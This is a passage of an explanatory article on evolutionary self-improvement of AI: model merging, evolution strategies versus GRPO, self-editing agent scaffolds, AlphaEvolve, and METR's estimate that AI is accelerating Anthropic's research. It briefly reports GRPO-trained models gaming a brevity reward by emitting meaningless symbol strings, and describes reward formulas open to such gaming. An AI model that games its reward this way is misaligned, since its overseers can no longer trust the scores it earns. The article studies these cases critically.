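Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Suppose a tiny network receives two positive numbers, *x* and *y*, and computes *x* − *y*. In network A, the first unit passes on *x* with an output weight of +1, and the second passes on *y* with an output weight of −1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also computes *x* − *y*. Averaging the weights of these two parents produces a child whose units each compute (*x* + *y*)/2 and whose output weights are both zero, so it always outputs zero.

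Models trained separately from random starting weights have this problem on a huge scale. Models that start from the same base and receive a moderate amount of further training usually keep their units in corresponding roles, so their weights line up much as the bits do in the jump problem. Merging therefore works best between closely related models, which limits the variety available in a population.

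#### Evolving the recipe

In 2024, Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used evolution to find recipes for merging models. They combined a Japanese-language model with models trained for mathematics, and the merged model solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of its parents. The task suits recombination well because it needs two abilities that the parents had separately.

M2N2, a successor from 2025, also evolves the boundaries between the groups of weights that come from each parent. Its models compete for credit on individual examples, which helps specialists survive, and it pairs parents with complementary strengths. Sakana AI's researchers used it to evolve a handwritten-digit classifier from scratch and to merge language models and image generators. Recognizing digits is very easy by current standards, so the result does not show that merging could produce a language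 model from random weights.

*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean company VIDRAFT, applies the idea to general reasoning. It uses 14 numbers to describe each recipe for combining parent models. Some of them set the share of each parent's changes to use in certain layers. An evolutionary search adjusts these numbers instead of billions of weights. It first screens recipes with an estimate that takes little compute, then builds the best candidates and tests them on reasoning problems. The search also uses a diagnostic that compares how parts of each parent respond to reasoning prompts and to everyday ones, and one of the 14 numbers sets how much the search relies on it.

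The parents of the main 27-billion-weight model were Qwen3.5-27B and a version of it trained on reasoning text written by Claude Opus 4.6. The search took about five hours on one high-end graphics processor.

#### Children against their parents

The child did better than both parents on eight of nine benchmarks. The table shows the largest gain, the only loss and the result that Kim and colleagues emphasize. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, ARC-Challenge tests school science (it is unrelated to the ARC puzzles), and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

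| Benchmark | Qwen parent | Claude-trained parent | Simple merge | Evolved child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 71.0% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| MMLU | 75.4% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 77.6% |

On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the child beat its better parent by 0.7 points, or between one and two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged many runs, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions the test includes. The search also selected recipes by their scores on reasoning benchmarks, and picking the best of many candidates can itself produce a small lead. On six of the other benchmarks, the gain over the better parent was also under one point. ARC-Challenge was the only one with a clearly larger gain, 3.9 points.

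Some of the child's reasoning ability came from ordinary training, because one parent had learned from Claude's answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that merging can't supply a skill that both parents lack. The evolutionary search can combine existing abilities, but further progress would need new parents with abilities the current ones lack.

There is little evidence on breeding models over several generations. Kim and colleagues bred one line of models with about 4 billion weights for three generations, adding a new outside parent each time. They report 85.0 percent on GPQA Diamond for the second generation and about 60 percent for the third, but the figures may not be comparable because the second-generation model answered by majority vote over eight attempts. The third generation's main success was on a test of Korean language and culture. Kim and colleagues say it beat both parents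 on certain targeted tests, but these results don't show steady gains in general reasoning over three generations.

The third-generation model is also the exception to the rule that merged models share an ancestor. It combined parts of a standard language model with parts of a different type of network, after a program matched the components by role and size. Kim and colleagues call merging unrelated base models in general an open problem.

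### Evolution without crossover

Researchers can also evolve a model's weights directly. An *evolution strategy* makes copies of a model, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, scores the copies, and shifts the original weights toward those of the copies that scored best. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) did this for language models with up to 8 billion weights, using 30 altered copies per round. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights.

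The update after each round is

θ(new) = θ(old) + (α/*N*) × Σ *z*ᵢεᵢ,

where *N* is the number of copies, α sets the size of the step, εᵢ is the noise added to copy *i*, and *z*ᵢ is that copy's score relative to the average, in standard deviations. Suppose there are only two copies. The noise for one weight is +1 in the first copy, which scores 60, and −1 in the second, which scores 40. Their *z* values are +1 and −1, so the average of *z*ε is +1 and the weight rises by α.

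This is mutation without crossover in the usual sense, because no child takes some weights from one parent and some from another. But all the copies contribute to the next model, and specialists in evolution strategies often call this weighted averaging a form of recombination. With enough copies, the average points in the direction that raises the expected score fastest, which ordinary gradient-based training also estimates. Evolution strategies find this direction without the memory-intensive calculations that gradient-based training requires.

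#### Results and replications

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, on all seven models. They raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 points, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO.

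They also trained a model to answer questions briefly. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless the penalty for drifting from the original model was strong enough. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this, even without a penalty.

A replication found a different ranking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy and another implementation of GRPO. They tested two models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both groups tested the same two small models on Countdown:

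| Countdown accuracy, percent | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.0 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |

GRPO did far better in the replication than in the original experiment for both models, while the evolution strategy improved for only one. A weak GRPO baseline may therefore explain much of the evolution strategy's original lead, although differences in settings and scoring could also have contributed. Still, the evolution strategy came within about four points of GRPO in six of the seven comparisons it lost, which is impressive for a method that searches billions of weights with random noise.

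Abdi and colleagues also found that training a model on Countdown with the evolution strategy reduced its accuracy on a test of everyday common sense. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent from its peak and kept falling after Countdown scores had stopped improving. GRPO caused no such decline. The evolution strategy changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO did, which Abdi and colleagues think explains the forgetting. Losing old skills while learning new ones would be a serious problem for a system that is supposed to become more general.

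Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that explanation. They found that the larger changes, a small share of the total, produced nearly all the improvement, while most of the others had little effect. Other abilities stayed largely intact under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier forgetting to training too long on too few examples, as Abdi and colleagues had used only 200.

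In their comparison, GRPO improved a model's first answer more on average, but the evolution strategy did better when a model had 16 or 32 tries. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the untrained model in 15 of 18 comparisons with that many tries. GRPO tends to concentrate on a few kinds of solution, while the evolution strategy keeps more variety. That variety could help a search with a reliable checker, which needs only one correct attempt among many, but it is less useful for an agent that has to be right the first time.

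### Training the improver

In all the scaffold experiments so far, the base model that proposes edits never learns from their results, although later scaffolds may help it. *Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains this model to propose better edits, evolving its weights together with a scaffold. A second copy of the model attempts the tasks and stays frozen. Both copies start as the same model, which is Qwen3.8-27B in the main experiments.

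Each cycle works as follows:

1. The improver edits a scaffold drawn from a tree of earlier versions.
2. The frozen model attempts a set of tasks with the new scaffold.
3. The improver reads the results and decides whether to keep the scaffold, revise it or borrow a strategy from another branch.
4. If it chooses a revision or a borrowed strategy, it writes the change, and the frozen model attempts the tasks again.
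5. Training rewards the improver for the change in score. An edit that raises the share of solved tasks from 40 to 46 percent earns 0.06, and one that breaks the scaffold earns a penalty.

The improver gets credit for advising a change only if the logs contain evidence that the new mechanism ran. This makes it harder for the improver to earn a reward when the score rises by chance. In the system's version of crossover, the improver picks an idea from a library of strategies that worked elsewhere and rewrites it to fit the current scaffold.

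#### A better improver

The evolved scaffolds solved 82.1 percent of Polyglot test tasks, compared with 62.6 percent for the next-best system, Group-Evolving Agents. On SWE-bench Verified, they solved 48.3 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, they led by only two points. Group-Evolving Agents solved only 25.0 percent on SWE-bench in this comparison, so its earlier advantage over other systems does not hold in every setting.

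These comparisons mix several differences between the systems. A more direct test gave trained and untrained improvers the same parent scaffolds, search method and frozen model:

| Test | Untrained improver | Trained improver |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| LoCoMo | 47.2 | 56.5 |
| LongMemEval | 57.1 | 67.7 |

LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether an agent can answer questions about long past conversations. The search evolved scaffolds on LoCoMo without testing them on LongMemEval, so the gain on LongMemEval is evidence of transfer. The 5-point gain on SWE-bench could be due to chance (*p* = 0.086), but the evidence for the Polyglot gain is much stronger (*p* = 0.001).

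This is among the clearest evidence that a system can get better at improving agents. Formatting fixes may explain much of the hyperagents' gain, but here the untrained improver already produced working agents, so the trained one had to do more than fix the format of their answers. However, training takes extra computation, and the comparison doesn't show how well the untrained improver would have done with that computation spent on a larger search.

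Xu and colleagues report that crossover added 4.1 points on Polyglot, far less than the 16 points from training. They also ran the search with GPT-5 mini, whose weights they couldn't train. In that test, Evo² solved 48.3 percent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 24.4 percent for the best rival. The comparison favors Evo² because they reported the better of its two top-ranked scaffolds but tested only one for each rival.

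How well the gains carried over to SWE-bench depended on the benchmark used to evolve the scaffold. A scaffold evolved on LiveCodeBench solved 43.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 29.0 percent for the best rival. One evolved on Polyglot solved only 21.0 percent, about the same as the rivals. Small programming exercises may do little to make the improver develop the tools an agent needs for large projects.

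Evo² could become more fully recursive, because each round of training produces a better improver, which then produces the edits for the next round. But people designed the training method and the rewards, and the improver can't change either. Xu and colleagues report the improver's overall gain from training but not its gain in each round, so their results don't show whether a better improver also learns faster.

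## Evolutionary search on tests of general reasoning

The evolved agents described so far mostly improved at programming. Some of their gains carried over to harder software repairs or to mathematics grading, but neither task is a test of general reasoning. Several groups have run evolutionary systems on such tests.

### How researchers measure general reasoning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because enough practice can produce almost any level of skill. According to the ARC Prize foundation's *ARC-AGI Series*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills on unknown tasks. He designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure it. The foundation now runs the tests.

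Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first input has a red dot on the left edge and a gray wall down the middle, and the output adds a red line from the dot to the wall. The second pair does the same with a blue dot on the right edge. The test input has a green dot on the top edge and a horizontal wall below it. The added line is horizontal in both examples, but most people would see that the green line should run down to the wall. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

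ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but is harder for AI. About three quarters of the people who try a given puzzle solve it. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people can solve all of them. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among only those who finished it.

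Developers can train models for a test like this even if the exact puzzles are secret. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a broad battery of tests covering ten abilities from a standard theory of human cognition, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 percent overall and about zero on storing new long-term memories. Because the weights are equal, a system could score 90 percent and still lack an ability that most real work depends on.

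The research group METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Long tasks require planning and recovery from mistakes, which short puzzles hardly test. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long time horizon is weak evidence of ability in other subjects.

### Where the strongest models stand

The strongest models score close to the maximum on the ARC tests. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-scaffold figures in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. Between moves, the standard scaffold keeps only the notes a model writes, while the provider's scaffold also keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

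| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's scaffold | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

In spring 2026, the best models still scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still doesn't call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

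*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

A model can be highly capable in one area and still score low in another. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, when it scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move.

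Most of this ability comes from gradient training, first on text that people wrote and then on tasks with answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. An evolutionary system that calls one of these models starts with that ability, so its final score is less informative than its lead over the same model working alone, preferably at the same cost.

### Evolving answers to ARC puzzles

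ARC suits evolutionary search because each puzzle includes example inputs and outputs that can be used to measure a candidate program's fitness. If a program gets two of three examples right, the search can keep it and ask a language model to repair it. A program that reproduces every example is a good guess at the puzzle's rule, though it may still be wrong.

Jeremy Berman used this method in December 2024. His system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs, tested them on the examples and gave the best ones back to the model for revision. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 53.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, at a total cost of $2,900. In September 2025, Berman switched from programs to plain English instructions and used Grok 4 as the base model. The model wrote 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle and revised the best five. If none reproduced all the examples, the model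 wrote new sets that drew on several of the best, which is a form of recombination.

Poetiq, a start-up, built a system in which Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly proposes, checks and revises its solutions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes such refinement loops as the theme of 2025 and includes evolutionary program search among them.

| System | Test | Base model alone | With search |
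|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% |
| Berman, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16%, $2.17 a puzzle | 29.4%, $30.40 a puzzle |
| Poetiq, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31%, $0.81 a puzzle | 54%, about $30 a puzzle |

The gains are large, but Berman's second system cost about 14 times as much to run as its base model, and Poetiq's cost about 37 times as much. These figures don't show what the base models would have scored if the same money had been spent on independent attempts and a vote among them. At the start of December 2025, Poetiq's system was well ahead of the best commercial model, which scored 37.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 roughly matched Poetiq later that month, and less than a year later GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent with no evolutionary search around it.

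In the 2026 competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 percent. One of the top entries, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), resembles the earlier program searches. Several agents independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.2 percent on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component, so the result doesn't isolate the search's contribution. GRAFT, which recombines whole agents, gained under two points on ARC puzzles from its records of past runs.

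*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system that uses evolutionary search without a neural network. It evolves short programs that describe each puzzle as compactly as possible. The system solved 13.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, while pure language models scored zero when the test came out (ARC Prize, 2025). But people supplied the pattern-matchers that guide the search, so even this system did not have to discover basic ideas about objects and shapes.

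### Training on evolved programs

The most informative ARC experiment is SOAR, because it compares several methods that each test 6,000 programs per puzzle. It also changes the model's weights. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, alternate between search and training:

1. The model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle.
2. It makes 3,000 revisions. The search favors programs that get more of the examples right but also tries neglected ones.
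3. The programs vote on the answer, with more weight for those that fit the examples better.
4. The model trains on a selection of its own programs and successful repairs, and the next round starts with the improved model.

Most programs are wrong, which would leave little to train on, so SOAR relabels them. If a program was supposed to rotate a shape but reflected it instead, it is still a correct answer to a different puzzle whose outputs are reflections. SOAR creates that puzzle and adds it to the training data along with the program.

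The table shows the percentage of 400 ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles solved by each of five open models.

| Model | One program | 6,000 separate programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | The same search after SOAR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.0 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 1.8 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 44.9 |
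| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

The difference between the third and fourth columns shows how much evolution helped. With the same number of programs, selecting and revising them scored 6 to 12 points higher than writing them all independently. Training added another 19 to 23 points. It took a lot of extra computation, but Pourcel and colleagues report that a model trained for one round still beat the untrained one when both used the same total computation. The untrained 7-billion-weight model stopped improving after about 5,200 programs per puzzle, so a longer search would not have closed the gap.

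Part of this gain came from better repairs. In a test on the training puzzles, an untrained model wrote programs, which were then revised by either a model trained on successful repairs or an untrained one. The search solved 42.9 percent of the puzzles with the trained reviser and 34.8 percent with the untrained one. The system therefore got better at improving programs, at least on the kind of puzzle it had practiced.

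Sharing programs between models helped even more than practice. After training on programs from its own search, Mistral Large 2 solved 28.5 percent of the test puzzles, about two points more than before. After training on programs from all five models, it solved 40.1 percent, though the shared data also covered more rounds, which may explain some of the difference. Mistral Large 2 was the largest of the five and had the best score before training, so imitating a larger model can't explain its gain, as it could for a smaller model. The others must have found programs that it had missed. This is good evidence for one premise of the population argument, that different members find different useful things, although the models exchanged training data and not parts of themselves.

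The final scores include two rounds of practice on the test puzzles without their answers. Pooling the votes of all five models, which used five times as many programs, raised the result to 52 percent. Pourcel and colleagues found that the gains shrank from round to round, and they suspect the programs had become too similar. They tested SOAR only on ARC, so its gains may reflect skill at grid puzzles more than general reasoning.

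### SICA on coding and on reasoning

The self-improving coding agent (SICA) provides the best comparison between coding and reasoning because the same method was run on both. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that could edit all of its own scaffold while the model weights stayed fixed. It could open and overwrite files, run commands and call sub-agents. One sub-agent used the reasoning model o3-mini, and most of the others used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A separate process checked the agent every 30 seconds and could cancel it if it got stuck.

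In each round, the best agent so far studies the archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement and writes it. "Best" depends on speed and cost as well as accuracy:

*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds).

An agent that solves a task for $2 in 120 seconds scores 0.85. One that runs out of time loses half its total score. The formula gives nearly 0.5 to an agent that gives up immediately, about the same as to one that solves the task just within the cost and time limits.

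The main run had 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. Robeyns and colleagues used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench and two tests of their own, one on editing files and one on finding where a program defines a name. Selected rounds show how uneven the progress was:

| Round | SWE-bench | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
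| 0 | 17% | 65% | 82% | 35% |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | 88% | 31% |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | 88% | 40% |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | 86% | 40% |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | 94% | 34% |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | 91% | 40% |

The rise on SWE-bench is far too large to be luck, even though 53 percent is the best of 16 scores and a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points. The six-point rise on LiveCodeBench amounts to three problems and could easily be noise.

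The useful edits were mostly tools. The first agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, and it soon built editors that replaced selected parts. In round 9, it added a tool that finds definitions by analyzing the structure of the code. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably lowered the first score, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower costs. With the same Claude model, an agent designed by people solved 51 percent of the SWE-bench tasks used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine. The sets of tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that SICA mainly fixed a weakness in its first agent. The search also had trouble finding new ideas, and a poor early idea, such as a fixation on storing open files, tended to lead to variations on the same idea.

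A second run used questions from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The agent added a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and several procedures for checking its answers, but its average score barely changed from about 76 percent.

### Missing tools or no room to improve

Robeyns and colleagues suggest that scaffolding can add little when the model already does well. However, the agent's average of 76 percent left room for improvement, and newer models have since scored higher. On its high setting, o3-mini alone scored 87 percent on AIME and 79 percent on GPQA, so the agent did worse on average than one of its own components could. Passing every question to o3-mini and returning its answer might have gained several points, and the main agent often did simply delegate. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning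 steps interrupted a model that had learned to reason without them.

The other explanation, that a scaffold helps when the model lacks some means of using its ability, fits the coding results better. Repairing a large project requires finding and editing the right file. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that performance on such work depends on the agent's interface to the code as well as the model. A LiveCodeBench problem contains everything the solver needs, so a better file editor hardly helps. SICA gained little on LiveCodeBench, even though it started lower there than on the reasoning questions and had more room to improve.

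Results from text-based games also suggest that self-improvement can fail even when there is plenty of room for it. In Zhou (2026), *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, a frozen DeepSeek model rewrote its own scaffold and the strategy it used for rewriting. Progress rose by 15 to 39 points in four games of moderate difficulty but did not rise in NetHack, a very hard dungeon game with plenty of room for improvement. Zhou attributes this to the model's limits and a lack of useful feedback. Zhou also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play, so the gains in the easier games may partly have made up for that loss.

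Scaffolds can matter a great deal for reasoning too, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent when it had to rely on its own notes and 99.9 percent when it kept its earlier reasoning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 percent with the same weights, though the team reran games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

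These models lacked a reliable record of what they had already tried, which the AIME and GPQA questions don't require. People designed both scaffolds, but an evolutionary search could plausibly find something similar, since hyperagents wrote memory files without being told to. Such a search might therefore raise reasoning scores substantially on long, unfamiliar tasks, where a model has to remember and test its own guesses, but add almost nothing on questions it can answer in a single response.

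## What is observed inside AI companies

AI companies use their models to help build better ones, in a process that involves much more than a program editing its own code. Researchers and coding agents propose changes to a model's design, training data or training method and test them in small experiments. They combine the changes that work, and a long training run on thousands of chips produces new weights. The new model then helps with the next round. A major new model often starts from random weights, so it inherits mostly code, data and people's knowledge from earlier models.

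*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest spent on experiments. A company's research can therefore speed up because AI writes code faster or picks better experiments, but also because the company hired more people or bought more chips.

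### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clear case of evolutionary search improving a company's own AI development. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve draws some of the better programs from its archive and shows them to a language model.
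3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. The best working programs join the archive and can become parents.

The model receives several earlier programs at once, so it can combine their ideas as well as mutate one of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to keep the archive varied. One is to evolve several populations separately. The other is to keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, so that an unusual design can survive even with a lower score.

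Google put several of AlphaEvolve's results into production. One evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another result gave a 23 percent speedup to a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve is built on Gemini models, so Gemini helped reduce the time needed to train its successors.

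This loop is real but weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, ordinary progress saves 1 percent of that computation about every three days. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said they take months to feed back into the next version.

Evolution contributed something beyond the language model. In tests on two mathematical problems, results were worse when Google DeepMind turned evolution off and had the model start from the same program every time. There is no such comparison for the production savings, so engineers using the same models might have found similar improvements another way.

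Researchers have since applied AlphaEvolve to many other problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes new mathematical constructions that AlphaEvolve found and cites work that used it to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. Other groups have released similar open-source programs, including ShinkaEvolve. But people still have to define success, which can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

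### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its value. Writing code is also only part of the job. If coding took half an engineer's time and AI eliminated that time, the engineer could finish twice as many of the same projects, not eight times as many. The company has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. On the other hand, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than double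 what an individual researcher gets done.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges the strongest reading of the fourfold figure very unlikely. On that reading, the company gains as much from AI as it would if its staff could do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast.

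Surveys elsewhere give lower figures. The median technical worker surveyed by METR (2026) reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Controlled experiments would provide better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that many developers no longer wanted to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those who rely on AI most may be the ones who decline, so the experiment probably understates AI's effect.

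Anthropic also gives each new model the same small training program and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This task closely resembles the evolutionary experiments, because the agent repeatedly changes a program and measures the result against a fixed target. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster.

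In a less structured test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week, while the agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours and $18,000 of computation. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

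### METR's assessment

METR had access to much more of Anthropic's data. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR's staff examined internal benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

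METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

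Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data put this figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but that this reading no longer fits once unreleased models are included.

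METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace has doubled, without AI it would be roughly 1.2 times the old rate. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons for public models. These have lengthened quickly too, but they don't show the cause either.

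Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a factor of two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

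Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to improving its successors, while others reserve it for fully automated development or for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's loop meets the first definition, but it is not fully automated because people still set the research directions, and a single increase in pace does not establish faster-than-exponential growth.

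### Choosing experiments

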